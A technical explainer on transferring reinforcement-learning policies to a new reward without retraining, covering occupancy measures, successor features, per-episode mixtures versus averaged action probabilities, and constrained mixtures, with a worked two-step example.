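# Transferring policies to a new reward function by combining source policies

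## Tasks that share their dynamics and differ in reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment changes, and a number called the reward scores each step. Training produces a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that suits one reward function. The same policy may do badly under a different reward function, even if the environment works the same way. If there is no time to retrain, an agent that has already trained on several reward functions in the same environment can reuse those policies. It can pick one at random for each episode, choose one in each state, or, for policies of a suitable kind, multiply their action probabilities. Describing how close each method comes to the best policy for the new reward requires a few definitions.

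### Markov decision processes

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a distribution $\mu$ over starting states, transition probabilities $p(s'\mid s,a)$, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The transition probabilities are the environment's dynamics. A policy $\pi$ assigns each action a probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ in each state, and a deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state.

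The return of an episode is its discounted total reward,

$$G = r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 r(s_2,a_2) + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one. The expected return of a policy $\pi$ is $J(\pi)$. Its action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. A policy is optimal for $r$ if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state.

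### The transfer problem

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, hold every part of the MDP fixed except the reward. The agent starts with source policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$, where $\pi_i$ is optimal for the source reward $r_i$. It is then given a target reward $r_T$ and must act without further training, though it may evaluate its source policies on $r_T$ and combine them. The difference $r_T - r_i$ is the reward shift from source $i$. One of their examples is a factory whose production line stays the same while the prices of its products change. They judge an agent by the policy it follows once it knows the target reward, before it improves that policy. They consider transfer successful if training on more source tasks never makes the agent perform worse.

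Researchers have not fully settled how much computation "no retraining" permits. In *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) exclude fine-tuning and planning because both produce behaviour that the agent had not already stored. Their strictest standard requires a method whose computation does not grow with the number of stored behaviours. A search through $n$ source policies does not meet this standard, and they treat it as a borderline case. The distinction hardly matters for a library of five or ten policies.

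Robots are the most literal example of tasks that share their dynamics and differ in reward. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, trained a policy for a Unitree G1 humanoid that takes a description of the task as an extra input. When an operator supplies a new reward function, averaging over stored samples converts it into a vector, and the robot acts on that vector with no further training. The method uses one adjustable policy instead of $n$ separate ones, but it relies on the same successor features that a library of source policies can use. Their simulations also hint at the effect of changing the dynamics: average return on the reward tasks was 221.9 in the simulator used for training and 207.3 in a different one.

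When a hazard map changes, the penalties move but the dynamics stay the same. Chehade, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *TRAM*, mention a robot that receives a temporary keep-out region and a navigation agent that receives a revised map of dangers. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) tests a change of this kind. The agent kept its learned predictions of where its behaviour leads and refitted only its reward and cost functions, and the region it treated as permitted moved quickly towards the new layout. The paper cautions that states that did not matter before the change may matter after it, and that refitting the reward will not help much if the features learned earlier barely distinguish those states.

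Language models fit the definition well. In *Collab* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025), the state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the transition appends that token, so the dynamics cannot change. Several models, each tuned to its own reward, serve as the source policies, and a new reward model supplies the target reward. The source rewards are usually hidden, often because they are proprietary, so outsiders cannot calculate the reward shift. A guarantee stated in terms of that shift still holds, but it contains an unknown quantity. Chehade and colleagues say their guarantees do not cover their own language-model experiment.

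### Occupancy measures

With the dynamics fixed, a policy's behaviour is the same whatever reward anyone attaches to it. The occupancy measure records that behaviour:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

This is the discounted share of time that the policy spends on each state-action pair. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. If the episode stops with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step, then $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent is in state $s$ taking action $a$ when the episode stops.

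Expected return is the inner product of this vector with the reward, up to a constant. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, give the derivation, which only regroups a sum. Write the expected return step by step, then collect all the terms that belong to the same state-action pair:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_t \gamma^t\sum_{s,a}\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t=s,a_t=a)\,r(s,a)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

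The regrouping is valid because the infinite sum converges when rewards are bounded and $\gamma<1$. Given $d^\pi$, we can therefore evaluate $\pi$ under a reward it was not trained on, using only multiplication and addition. Subtracting the expressions for two rewards shows that a change in reward affects a policy's return only through the pairs that the policy visits. Even a large change at pairs that the policy never visits leaves its return the same, although it may well change which policy is optimal. Some definitions of risk start from $d^\pi$ because it also gives the share of time spent in a hazard.

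Not every list of shares is achievable, because an agent has to arrive in a state before it can act there. For every state $s$,

$$\sum_a d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}p(s\mid s',a')\,d(s',a').$$

The left side is the time spent in $s$. The right side is the time from starting in $s$ plus the time from transitions into $s$. Any non-negative vector $d$ that satisfies these equations is the occupancy measure of the policy $\pi(a\mid s)=d(s,a)/\sum_{a'}d(s,a')$. In states that the agent never reaches, this ratio is undefined and the policy can choose any action.

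In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, the occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a bounded solid with flat faces, defined by linear equations and non-negativity. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as the convex hull of the deterministic policies' occupancy measures, which is the set of all their weighted averages. It lies in a space of dimension $|S|(|A|-1)$.

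*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the corners of the set of occupancy measures are exactly the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. A deterministic policy's occupancy measure is zero for every action the policy does not take. If it were a weighted average of two others, they would have to be zero for the same actions, because no entry can be negative. All three would then describe the same choices in every visited state and so be identical. The deterministic policy's measure is therefore not an average of different points, which makes it a corner. Conversely, each corner uniquely maximizes expected reward for some reward function. Every reward function has at least one deterministic optimal policy, so the corner must be that policy's occupancy measure.

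Geometrically, a reward function is a direction, and an optimal deterministic policy corresponds to a corner that lies furthest in that direction. Each deterministic source policy also corresponds to a corner. The target reward is a new direction, and the corner furthest in that direction may not match any policy the agent has stored.

### Successor features

An occupancy measure has one entry for every state-action pair, which is hopeless for a humanoid robot or a language model. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review, gives this as the reason for tracking a smaller number of features that states have in common. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be a vector of $k$ features, and suppose that every reward of interest has the form

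$$r(s,a)=\phi(s,a)\cdot w .$$

The reward weights $w$ set how much each feature contributes to the reward. For a delivery robot, the features might be parcels delivered, metres driven and seconds spent in a crowded corridor. A new task changes only $w$.

The successor features of a policy are its expected discounted feature totals:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\phi(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,\phi(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^2\phi(s_2,a_2)+\dots\big]\quad\text{with } s_0=s \text{ and } a_0=a.$$

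Since $w$ is the same at every step, it comes out of the expectation, and

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w .$$

Barreto and colleagues use this to evaluate every source policy on a new task without running any of them. If the agent has stored $\psi^{\pi_i}$ for each source policy, it can compute all the action values as $\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot w_T$, where $w_T$ are the target weights. Generalized policy improvement then compares these values in each state. With $n$ source policies, this takes on the order of $n\times|A|\times k$ operations per state.

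To compute $\psi^\pi$, separate the first step from the rest. The first step contributes $\phi(s,a)$. Everything after it is the same kind of sum, started from the next state $s'$ and the next action $a'$, and discounted once:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a)=\phi(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p,\;a'\sim\pi}\big[\psi^\pi(s',a')\big].$$

This is the Bellman equation for successor features. It is the ordinary Bellman equation for action values with a vector in place of the reward, so the usual algorithms for learning values also learn $\psi^\pi$, one feature at a time.

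Successor features are a compressed occupancy measure. Average $\psi^\pi$ over the starting state and the policy's first action, and the same regrouping as before gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim\mu,\;a_0\sim\pi}\big[\psi^\pi(s_0,a_0)\big]=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)\,\phi(s,a).$$

If every state-action pair has its own "one-hot" feature, equal to 1 on that pair and 0 elsewhere, the right-hand side is the occupancy measure divided by $1-\gamma$, so no information is lost. With fewer features, the map from occupancy measures to feature totals is a linear projection, as *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) notes for finite-horizon problems. This projection flattens the polytope into a smaller one, so policies that behave differently can map to the same point, and no choice of $w$ will then separate them.

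The assumption $r=\phi\cdot w$ can always be satisfied for a single known reward because, as Barreto and colleagues point out, the reward can serve as one of its own features. This is not possible for a target reward that arrives after the features are fixed. The usual remedy is to choose $w$ by least squares, so that $\phi\cdot w$ comes as close to the new reward as the features allow. According to *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), the fit is exact when the reward is a linear combination of the features. Otherwise, there is an error that a more accurate $\psi^\pi$ cannot remove.

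### A two-step example

A small MDP can show all of this in numbers. An episode starts in state $s_0$. Action $a$ leads to state $s_A$ and action $b$ leads to state $s_B$. From either state, the agent chooses $a$ or $b$ once more, and the episode ends. The possible routes are aa, ab, ba and bb.

There is no discounting, so $\gamma=1$. *Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) allows this for successor features when episodes have a fixed length, and it also works for occupancy measures. The normalizing factor $1-\gamma$ would be zero, so the occupancy measure here omits it and counts expected visits per episode. Its entries add up to 2 because each episode has two steps, and expected return is the sum of visits times rewards. Halving the entries gives shares of the steps.

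Source reward 1 gives 1 each time the agent takes action $a$, and source policy 1 takes $a$ in every state. Source reward 2 and source policy 2 are the same with $b$ in place of $a$. The table lists visits in the order $(s_0,a)$, $(s_0,b)$, $(s_A,a)$, $(s_A,b)$, $(s_B,a)$, $(s_B,b)$.

| Route | Occupancy measure (visits) | Number of a's and b's | Source policy on this route |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 |
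| ab | (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1) | none |
| ba | (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1) | none |
| bb | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 2) | 2 |

Three states with two actions each give eight deterministic policies but only four occupancy measures, because a policy's choices in states it never reaches don't affect its occupancy measure. The dimension formula gives $3\times(2-1)=3$, and the polytope is a tetrahedron with one route at each corner.

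If the features count the two actions, then $\phi=(1,0)$ for action $a$ and $(0,1)$ for action $b$, so source reward 1 has weights $(1,0)$ and source reward 2 has weights $(0,1)$. By the Bellman equation, source policy 1's successor features for playing $b$ at the start are $(1,1)$, the sum of $(0,1)$ for that step and $(1,0)$ for the $a$ that the policy plays on reaching $s_B$. Source policy 1 never reaches $s_B$ when followed from the start, but its successor features can still include the step taken there because the policy specifies an action for that state.

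The two counts map the tetrahedron onto a line segment from $(2,0)$ to $(0,2)$, with ab and ba both at the midpoint. Suppose the target reward gives 1 for $a$ in $s_0$, 1 for $b$ in $s_A$, and 0 otherwise. Route ab then earns 2, aa earns 1, and the other two earn 0. A least-squares fit that weights the six pairs equally sets both reward weights to 1/3, so every route is worth 2/3 under the fitted reward and the fit can't distinguish ab from the others. Six one-hot features would represent this reward exactly and rank ab first, with a value of 2. Source policy 1 earns 1 on this target and source policy 2 earns 0.

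## Mixing source policies through their occupancy measures

The simplest way to combine source policies is to leave each one unchanged and vary only how often it runs. The agent fixes non-negative weights $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_n$ that add up to 1. In the resulting policy, called a mixture, the agent draws an index $i$ with probability $\alpha_i$ at the start of each episode and follows $\pi_i$ until the episode ends. Mutný, Janik and Krause (2022), in *Active Exploration via Experiment Design in Markov Chains*, build mixtures to plan drone flights that survey a tree genus. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) classes a mixture as a non-stationary policy, because the agent's action in a state also depends on the index it drew at step 0.

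### The mixture identity

Once the agent has drawn $i$, it behaves exactly like $\pi_i$. The probability that it is at a given state-action pair at step $t$ is therefore

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{mix}}(s_t=s,a_t=a)=\sum_i \alpha_i \Pr\nolimits_{\pi_i}(s_t=s,a_t=a).$$

Multiply both sides by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ and add over all steps. The left side becomes the mixture's occupancy measure and the right side becomes the weighted average of the sources' measures:

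$$d^{\alpha}(s,a)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,d^{\pi_i}(s,a).$$

Expected return is the inner product of occupancy and reward, up to the constant $1/(1-\gamma)$, so for every reward $r$

$$J_r(\alpha)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,J_r(\pi_i).$$

The proof requires the draw to be independent of the starting state. If the agent picked $\pi_1$ more often in starting states where $\pi_1$ does well, each source policy would run from a different distribution of starting states, and the averages would no longer apply.

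A mixture's expected return is a weighted average of its sources' returns, so it can't exceed the best of them. Mixing therefore helps only when something besides expected return on one known reward matters. As the weights vary, $d^\alpha$ covers the source hull, the set of all convex combinations of the source policies' occupancy measures. In the two-step example, the source hull is the edge of the tetrahedron that joins aa to bb. With equal weights, the mixture earns 1/2 on that example's target reward, halfway between the returns of its two sources.

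The identity holds in expectation, so a short run of episodes can deviate from it. With two equally weighted sources and ten episodes, the draws split five and five only about a quarter of the time. Mutný and colleagues also test a rule they call tracking, which replaces the random draw by running the source whose share of past episodes is furthest below its weight.

### One stationary policy with the same occupancy

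An operator may prefer to deploy one policy that doesn't have to remember a draw. Dividing the mixture's occupancy measure by its total in each state gives such a policy:

$$\pi_\alpha(a\mid s)=\frac{d^\alpha(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}d^\alpha(s,a')}=\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i\,d^{\pi_i}(s)\,\pi_i(a\mid s)}{\sum_j\alpha_j\,d^{\pi_j}(s)},$$

where $d^{\pi_i}(s)$ is source $i$'s share of time in state $s$. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reaches the same construction through Bayes' rule. The weight on source $i$ in state $s$ is the probability that source $i$ is in charge, given that the agent is in $s$. Suppose two sources have equal weights, and the first spends 30% of its time in $s$ while the second spends 10%. In that state $\pi_\alpha$ follows the first source 75% of the time.

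To see why the occupancy survives, start from the flow equations of the previous section, which balance the time spent in each state against the time flowing into it. Every source satisfies them. They are linear, so the average $d^\alpha$ satisfies them too. Writing $d^\alpha(s,a)$ as $d^\alpha(s)\,\pi_\alpha(a\mid s)$ turns them into

$$d^\alpha(s')=(1-\gamma)\,\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_s d^\alpha(s)\sum_a\pi_\alpha(a\mid s)\,p(s'\mid s,a).$$

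The state occupancy of $\pi_\alpha$ solves the same system, which has only one solution. If there were two, their difference $x$ would equal $\gamma$ times the result of applying one transition to $x$. A transition can't increase the sum of absolute values, so $\lVert x\rVert_1\le\gamma\lVert x\rVert_1$. Since $\gamma<1$, $x$ must be zero. Hence $d^\alpha$ is the occupancy measure of $\pi_\alpha$.

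In episodes of fixed length, the agent can reach the same state at different steps. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a separate occupancy measure for each step and normalises each one. The recovered policy depends on both the step and the state, and it chooses uniformly among the actions in any state the mixture never reaches at that step.

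For language models, model $i$'s occupancy of a state is proportional to the probability that it generates the text so far. The recovered policy weights each model's next-token probabilities by $\alpha_i$ times that probability. The product of the recovered policy's next-token probabilities over a whole text equals the mixture's probability for that text, because only one sequence of actions leads to each state. If different action sequences can lead to the same state, $\pi_\alpha$ can switch sources mid-episode, and its returns may then have a different spread from the mixture's even though the occupancies agree.

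Conversely, *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) shows that any Markov policy (one whose action depends only on the state and the step) has the same occupancy measure as some mixture of deterministic policies. The agent can make all its random choices before the episode and write them in a table. Each table is a deterministic policy, so drawing a table at random is drawing from a mixture of deterministic policies. *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves a related result for problems in which every policy eventually reaches an end state, with a uniform limit on how long that takes. In these problems, a mixture of $d+1$ deterministic policies can match any policy's expected totals on $d$ criteria. Restricting an agent to mixtures therefore rules out very little, but an agent with a fixed library can mix only the policies it has stored, which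 may not include the ones it needs.

### Averaging action probabilities

It is tempting to skip the occupancies and average the policies themselves:

$$\bar\pi_\alpha(a\mid s)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,\pi_i(a\mid s).$$

Following $\bar\pi_\alpha$ means sampling a source policy independently at every step. Unlike the recovered policy $\pi_\alpha$, it does not weight each source by $d^{\pi_i}(s)$, so a source has the same influence in states it never visits as in states it visits most often.

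With equal weights in the two-step example, the two methods give:

| | Mixture | Averaged action probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Route aa | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Route ab | 0 | 1/4 |
| Route ba | 0 | 1/4 |
| Route bb | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Visits, in the earlier order | (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) |

Half of the averaged policy's episodes follow routes that neither source takes. Normalising the mixture's visits instead gives a policy that chooses $a$ or $b$ with equal probability at the start, then plays $a$ in $s_A$ and $b$ in $s_B$, so it follows only the routes aa and bb.

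The new routes may help or hurt. Suppose the only reward is 1 for playing $b$ in $s_A$. Both sources earn 0, and so does every mixture of them. An averaged policy with weight $\alpha$ on source policy 1 earns $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which peaks at 1/4. If the reward is instead a penalty of 10 for the same action, the sources and their mixtures still earn 0, but the averaged policy with equal weights loses 2.5 per episode on average. This loss can't be predicted from the sources' returns on the target, because they are 0 in both cases.

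Averaging is harmless in one special case, when the policies are all optimal for the same reward. *Combinations and Mixtures of Optimal Policies in Unichain Markov Decision Processes* proves that choosing among their actions at random in each state is then optimal too. The result concerns long-run average reward in problems where every policy eventually settles into a single recurring set of states. It does not cover source policies trained on different rewards.

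### The difficulty of finding the best averaged policy

The value $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ is a product of weights, and with many sources such products make the search for good weights very hard. Banijamali, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2018) study this problem, with costs in place of rewards, in *Optimizing over a Restricted Policy Class in Markov Decision Processes*. They call the averaged policies "mixtures", although a source policy is drawn afresh at every step. Their first theorem shows that, given a discounted MDP, a set of policies and a target cost, it is NP-hard to decide whether any averaged policy has an expected cost at or below the target.

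The proof encodes a graph problem. An independent set is a group of vertices with no edge between any two of them, and deciding whether a graph has an independent set of at least a given size is NP-complete. The MDP has one source policy per vertex. At the first step, source $i$ moves the agent to vertex $i$. At the second step, source $i$ sends the agent to a costly state if it stands on vertex $i$ or on a neighbour of $i$, and to a free state otherwise. An averaged policy makes two independent draws, so its cost is proportional to

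$$\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_jA_{ij},$$

where $A_{ij}=1$ if $i=j$ or an edge joins $i$ and $j$, and 0 otherwise. Spreading the weight evenly over an independent set of size $k$ brings this sum down to $1/k$, the chance that the two draws coincide. By a theorem of Motzkin and Straus, the lowest possible value is $1/k$ for the largest independent set in the graph. Anyone who could tell how low the cost can go could therefore solve the graph problem. In the same MDP a per-episode mixture draws only once, so it always ends in the costly state and its weights make no difference.

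The reduction also rules out efficient approximation to arbitrary accuracy unless P = NP. Banijamali and colleagues find this somewhat surprising, because finding the best of all possible policies takes only polynomial time. Some deterministic policy is optimal among all policies, but the best averaged policy may have to randomise.

### Searching over occupancy measures instead

To get around this, Banijamali and colleagues search over combinations of occupancy measures,

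$$\xi_\theta=\sum_i\theta_i\,d^{\pi_i},\qquad \sum_i\theta_i=1,$$

in which a weight $\theta_i$ may be negative and the length of $\theta$ has a fixed limit. Non-negative weights give the source hull. A negative weight goes beyond it, moving away from a poor source. Since the weights add up to 1, $\xi_\theta$ still satisfies the flow equations, but some of its entries may be negative. To turn it into a policy, they set those entries to zero and normalise in each state.

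The cost of the resulting policy is not a convex function of $\theta$, so the algorithm minimises a convex surrogate:

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{s,a}c(s,a)\,\xi_\theta(s,a)+\kappa\,U(\theta),$$

where $c$ is the cost function, $U(\theta)$ is the total size of the negative entries in $\xi_\theta$, and $\kappa$ sets the penalty on them. Each round draws a source uniformly, draws a state-action pair from that source's occupancy measure, and uses the pair to estimate a downhill direction for $\theta$. The algorithm returns the average $\hat\theta$ over all rounds. Once it has the source occupancies, it never needs to run another policy.

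The main guarantee compares the result with the best averaged policy, whose occupancy measure is $d^*$. With high probability,

$$J(\hat\theta)\le\min_\alpha J(\bar\pi_\alpha)+\min_\theta\left[\sum_i\theta_i\,(d^{\pi_i}-d^*)\cdot c+O\!\left(\max\left\{\tfrac{U(\theta)}{1-\gamma},\sqrt{\tfrac{U(\theta)}{1-\gamma}}\right\}\right)\right],$$

where $J$ is now a normalised cost, $d\cdot c$. This is weaker than it may look. If $\theta$ puts all its weight on one source, $U(\theta)$ is zero and the right-hand side is just that source's cost. The guarantee comes close to the best averaged policy only if some $\theta$ makes the bracket small. The theorem gives a running time polynomial in the number of states, although the abstract describes it as linear.

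Overlap between the sources is what makes a useful $\theta$ available. Suppose that for every pair of sources and every state-action pair, one source's occupancy is at least $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ times the other's. A large $\lambda$ means that the sources spend their time in much the same way. Let $d_1$ be the occupancy measure of the cheapest source and $d_m$ that of the dearest. Then $(1+\lambda)d_1-\lambda d_m$ has no negative entries, so it is a genuine occupancy measure, and its cost is

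$$J_1-\lambda(J_m-J_1).$$

With costs of 10 and 12 and $\lambda=2$, the new policy costs 6.

The method requires source policies that retain some randomness, but policies trained to optimality are often deterministic. If two deterministic sources choose different actions in a state that either of them visits, one occupancy is zero where the other is positive, so the overlap condition forces $\lambda=0$. Geometrically, both sources are corners of the polytope, and a line through two corners leaves the polytope as soon as it passes either one. In the two-step example, a negative weight on one source reproduces the other source's route.

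Strong overlap also limits how much averaging action probabilities could have helped. Banijamali and colleagues show that if the sources' state occupancies differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total absolute value, every averaged policy lies within $\varepsilon(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ of every source. At $\gamma=0.9$ this bound is $19\varepsilon$. Two distributions can differ by at most 2, so the bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.105.

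Their 2018 experiments controlled queues, where a lower cost is better:

| Problem | Best source | Best averaged policy found | Combined occupancies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One queue | 777.36 | 777.36 | about 447 |
| Four queues | 13.65 | 13.65 | 13.00 |
| Eight queues | 21.78 | 19.14 | 20.59 |

The single-queue problem used two deliberately chosen, very similar sources. Allowing averaging weights outside the range 0 to 1 lowered the cost to 533.60, still above 447. Averaging did better with eight queues, but evaluating each candidate policy took millions of simulated steps, while combining occupancies required simulating only the three sources. The combinations that beat the best source all used negative weights, as the mixture identity requires.

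### Estimating occupancies and predicted values

Running a mixture takes no occupancy measure at all. The agent needs estimates to predict the mixture's value or to recover a stationary policy.

If the dynamics are known and the states are few enough, a linear system gives the answer. Let $P_i$ be the matrix of state-to-state transition probabilities under $\pi_i$. The state occupancy, as a row vector, is

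$$d^{\pi_i}=(1-\gamma)\,\mu^\top(I-\gamma P_i)^{-1},$$

and multiplying each entry by $\pi_i(a\mid s)$ gives the state-action occupancy. The entries of the inverse matrix are expected discounted visit counts from each state to each other state. *ABI* (2026) carries the same relation over to agents that commit to several actions at a time, and uses the corresponding Bellman equation for training.

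For larger problems, the agent can run each source policy and record where it goes. Alatur and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error in the estimated returns. If returns lie between 0 and $B$, the average over $M$ independent episodes misses the true value by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $2\exp(-2M\varepsilon^2/B^2)$. For five sources with returns between 0 and 10, about 1,060 episodes per source are enough for all five estimates to be within 0.5 of their true values with 95% confidence. The agent can rescore its stored episodes when the target reward arrives, and the same bound holds as long as nobody chose that reward by looking at the episodes.

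Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates its estimates after every transition. Let $\psi^{\pi_i}(s)$ be source $i$'s successor features averaged over its action in $s$. After observing a move from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$, the update is

$$\hat\psi(s)\leftarrow\hat\psi(s)+\eta\,\frac{\pi_i(a\mid s)}{b(a\mid s)}\big[\phi(s,a)+\gamma\hat\psi(s')-\hat\psi(s)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $b$ is the policy that gathered the data. The ratio corrects for the difference between $b$ and $\pi_i$, so one record of experience can serve every source whose actions $b$ sometimes takes.

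Peng (2026), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data*, works out how much data this takes when the agent keeps a separate estimate for every state. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of transitions is

$$\frac{\varrho H^3}{p_{\min}\varepsilon^2}+h,$$

where $H=1/(1-\gamma)$, $\varrho$ bounds the policy ratio, and $p_{\min}$ is the long-run share of time that $b$ spends in its rarest state. The term $h$ is the longest expected travel time between two states when the process runs backwards. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the first term by 1,000. The rate carries over to successor features, with the number of features entering only through a logarithm, and a single bound covers all reward weights up to a given size. The target can therefore arrive after the learning is over. Peng also proves a matching lower bound, so a better algorithm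 couldn't remove the cubic growth in general.

Whatever the method, let $e_i$ be the error in source $i$'s predicted value on the target. The mixture's prediction is then off by

$$\sum_i\alpha_ie_i,$$

which is never larger than the worst single error. Independent errors partly cancel: with four equally weighted sources and equally noisy estimates, the standard error halves. If every prediction is within $\varepsilon$, choosing the weights that look best costs at most $2\varepsilon$ in true value. Negative weights lose this protection. In the four-queue experiment, the absolute values of the chosen weights added up to about 4, so errors in the source values could grow fourfold.

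With successor features, $e_i$ has two parts. The first comes from the error in $\hat\psi$ and is at most the length of that error times the length of the reward weights. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar bound to show how far a policy built on estimated successor features can fall short of the optimum. The second part arises when the features can't express the target reward, and *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) traces it to the part of the reward that the least-squares fit leaves out. In the two-step example, the fitted reward from the previous section gives the equal mixture a value of 2/3, but its true value is 1/2.

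If an agent first estimates the dynamics and then solves the linear system, its error can grow with the square of the horizon. In an episode of $T$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, if the errors in each next-state distribution add up to at most $\beta$, each step adds an error of at most $\beta T$ to the estimated return, for a total of at most $\beta T^2$. Alatur and colleagues state this bound with $\beta$ as the largest error in any single transition probability, but this omits a factor for the number of next states, across which small errors can add up.

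The recovered stationary policy is more sensitive to estimation errors than the predicted value. Computing it requires dividing one estimated occupancy by another, and in states that the sources rarely visit, both estimates may come from only a few samples. An error in the ratio changes the agent's actions and therefore which states it visits next. An agent that samples one source policy at the start of the episode avoids this problem because it follows the stored policy directly, without using the estimates.

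## When a mixture beats the best single source

By the mixture identity, no mixture can beat the best source on a single known reward. If $J_i$ is source $i$'s expected return on the target and $J_{\max}$ is the highest of these returns, the mixture falls short by

$$J_{\max}-\sum_i\alpha_iJ_i=\sum_i\alpha_i\,(J_{\max}-J_i)\ \ge\ 0.$$

A source that averages 5 points less than the best source and runs in 10% of episodes lowers the mixture's average return by half a point. The mixture matches the best source only if every source with positive weight ties for best, in which case any one of them would do as well alone.

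The obvious alternative to mixing is to evaluate every source policy on the target and follow the best one for the whole episode. Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021) call this the "set-max policy" in *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward*. A larger library doesn't give mixing an advantage, since even a mixture over all deterministic policies has no higher value than an optimal stationary policy, as Syed and Schapire point out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*.

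Let $J^*_T$ be the highest expected return that any policy can earn on the target. The loss that remains after choosing the best weights is

$$\Delta=J^*_T-\max_\alpha\sum_i\alpha_iJ_i=J^*_T-J_{\max}.$$

In the two-step example, when the target favours route ab, $\Delta=2-1=1$. The loss is zero only if some source is already optimal for the target. Otherwise the agent needs either more policies or a method that can leave the source hull. GPI can do this by choosing among the sources in each state.

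Mixing source policies is useful when the agent must keep some average below a limit, doesn't know the reward, or has an objective that is a curved function of the occupancy measure.

### Limits on average costs

Suppose there are $m$ costs, such as energy used or visits to a restricted area. Let $C_{ij}$ be source $i$'s expected total of cost $j$, and let $c_j$ be the limit on it. Expected costs average in the same way as expected returns, so the best admissible mixture solves

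$$\max_\alpha\sum_i\alpha_iJ_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i\alpha_iC_{ij}\le c_j\ \text{ for each } j,\qquad\sum_i\alpha_i=1,\quad\alpha_i\ge0.$$

This is a linear program with one unknown per source. It depends on the states and dynamics only through $J_i$ and $C_{ij}$, which the agent can estimate separately for each source. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) applies the same change of variables to the full set of policies, which turns a control problem that is not convex in the action probabilities into one that is convex in the occupancy measure.

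Suppose the reward in the two-step example is 0.6 for playing $a$ in $s_A$, 0.5 for playing $b$ in $s_B$, and 0 otherwise, so route aa earns 0.6 and route bb earns 0.5. Suppose also that at most 30% of episodes may pass through $s_A$. Source policy 1 always passes through $s_A$, so the only single source that meets the limit is the policy that takes bb, which earns 0.5. If the agent instead follows source policy 1 for the whole episode with probability $\alpha$, and the bb policy otherwise, it passes through $s_A$ in a share $\alpha$ of episodes and earns $0.5+0.1\alpha$ on average. The best allowed value is $\alpha=0.3$, which earns 0.53. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities with the same weights also keeps visits to $s_A$ at 30%, but it earns only 0.299 because 42% of episodes take routes ab and ba, which give no reward.

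A mixture can satisfy every limit even when each source in the library breaks one. If at most 60% of episodes may pass through $s_A$ and at most 60% through $s_B$, neither source is admissible alone. Any $\alpha$ between 0.4 and 0.6 satisfies both limits, and $\alpha=0.6$ earns 0.56.

With $m$ constraints, an optimal mixture needs at most $m+1$ sources. Suppose it uses more. Look for changes $\delta_i$ to the positive weights that leave every expected cost and the sum of the weights unchanged:

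$$\sum_i\delta_iC_{ij}=0\ \text{ for each } j,\qquad\sum_i\delta_i=0.$$

There are more unknowns than equations, so a nonzero solution $\delta$ exists. The agent can add a small multiple of $\delta$ to the weights, or subtract it, and the mixture stays admissible. Neither step changes the expected return, since otherwise one of them would improve a mixture that was already optimal. The agent can therefore keep moving in one direction until some weight reaches zero, then drop that source. Repeating this leaves at most $m+1$ sources, or two for a single constraint.

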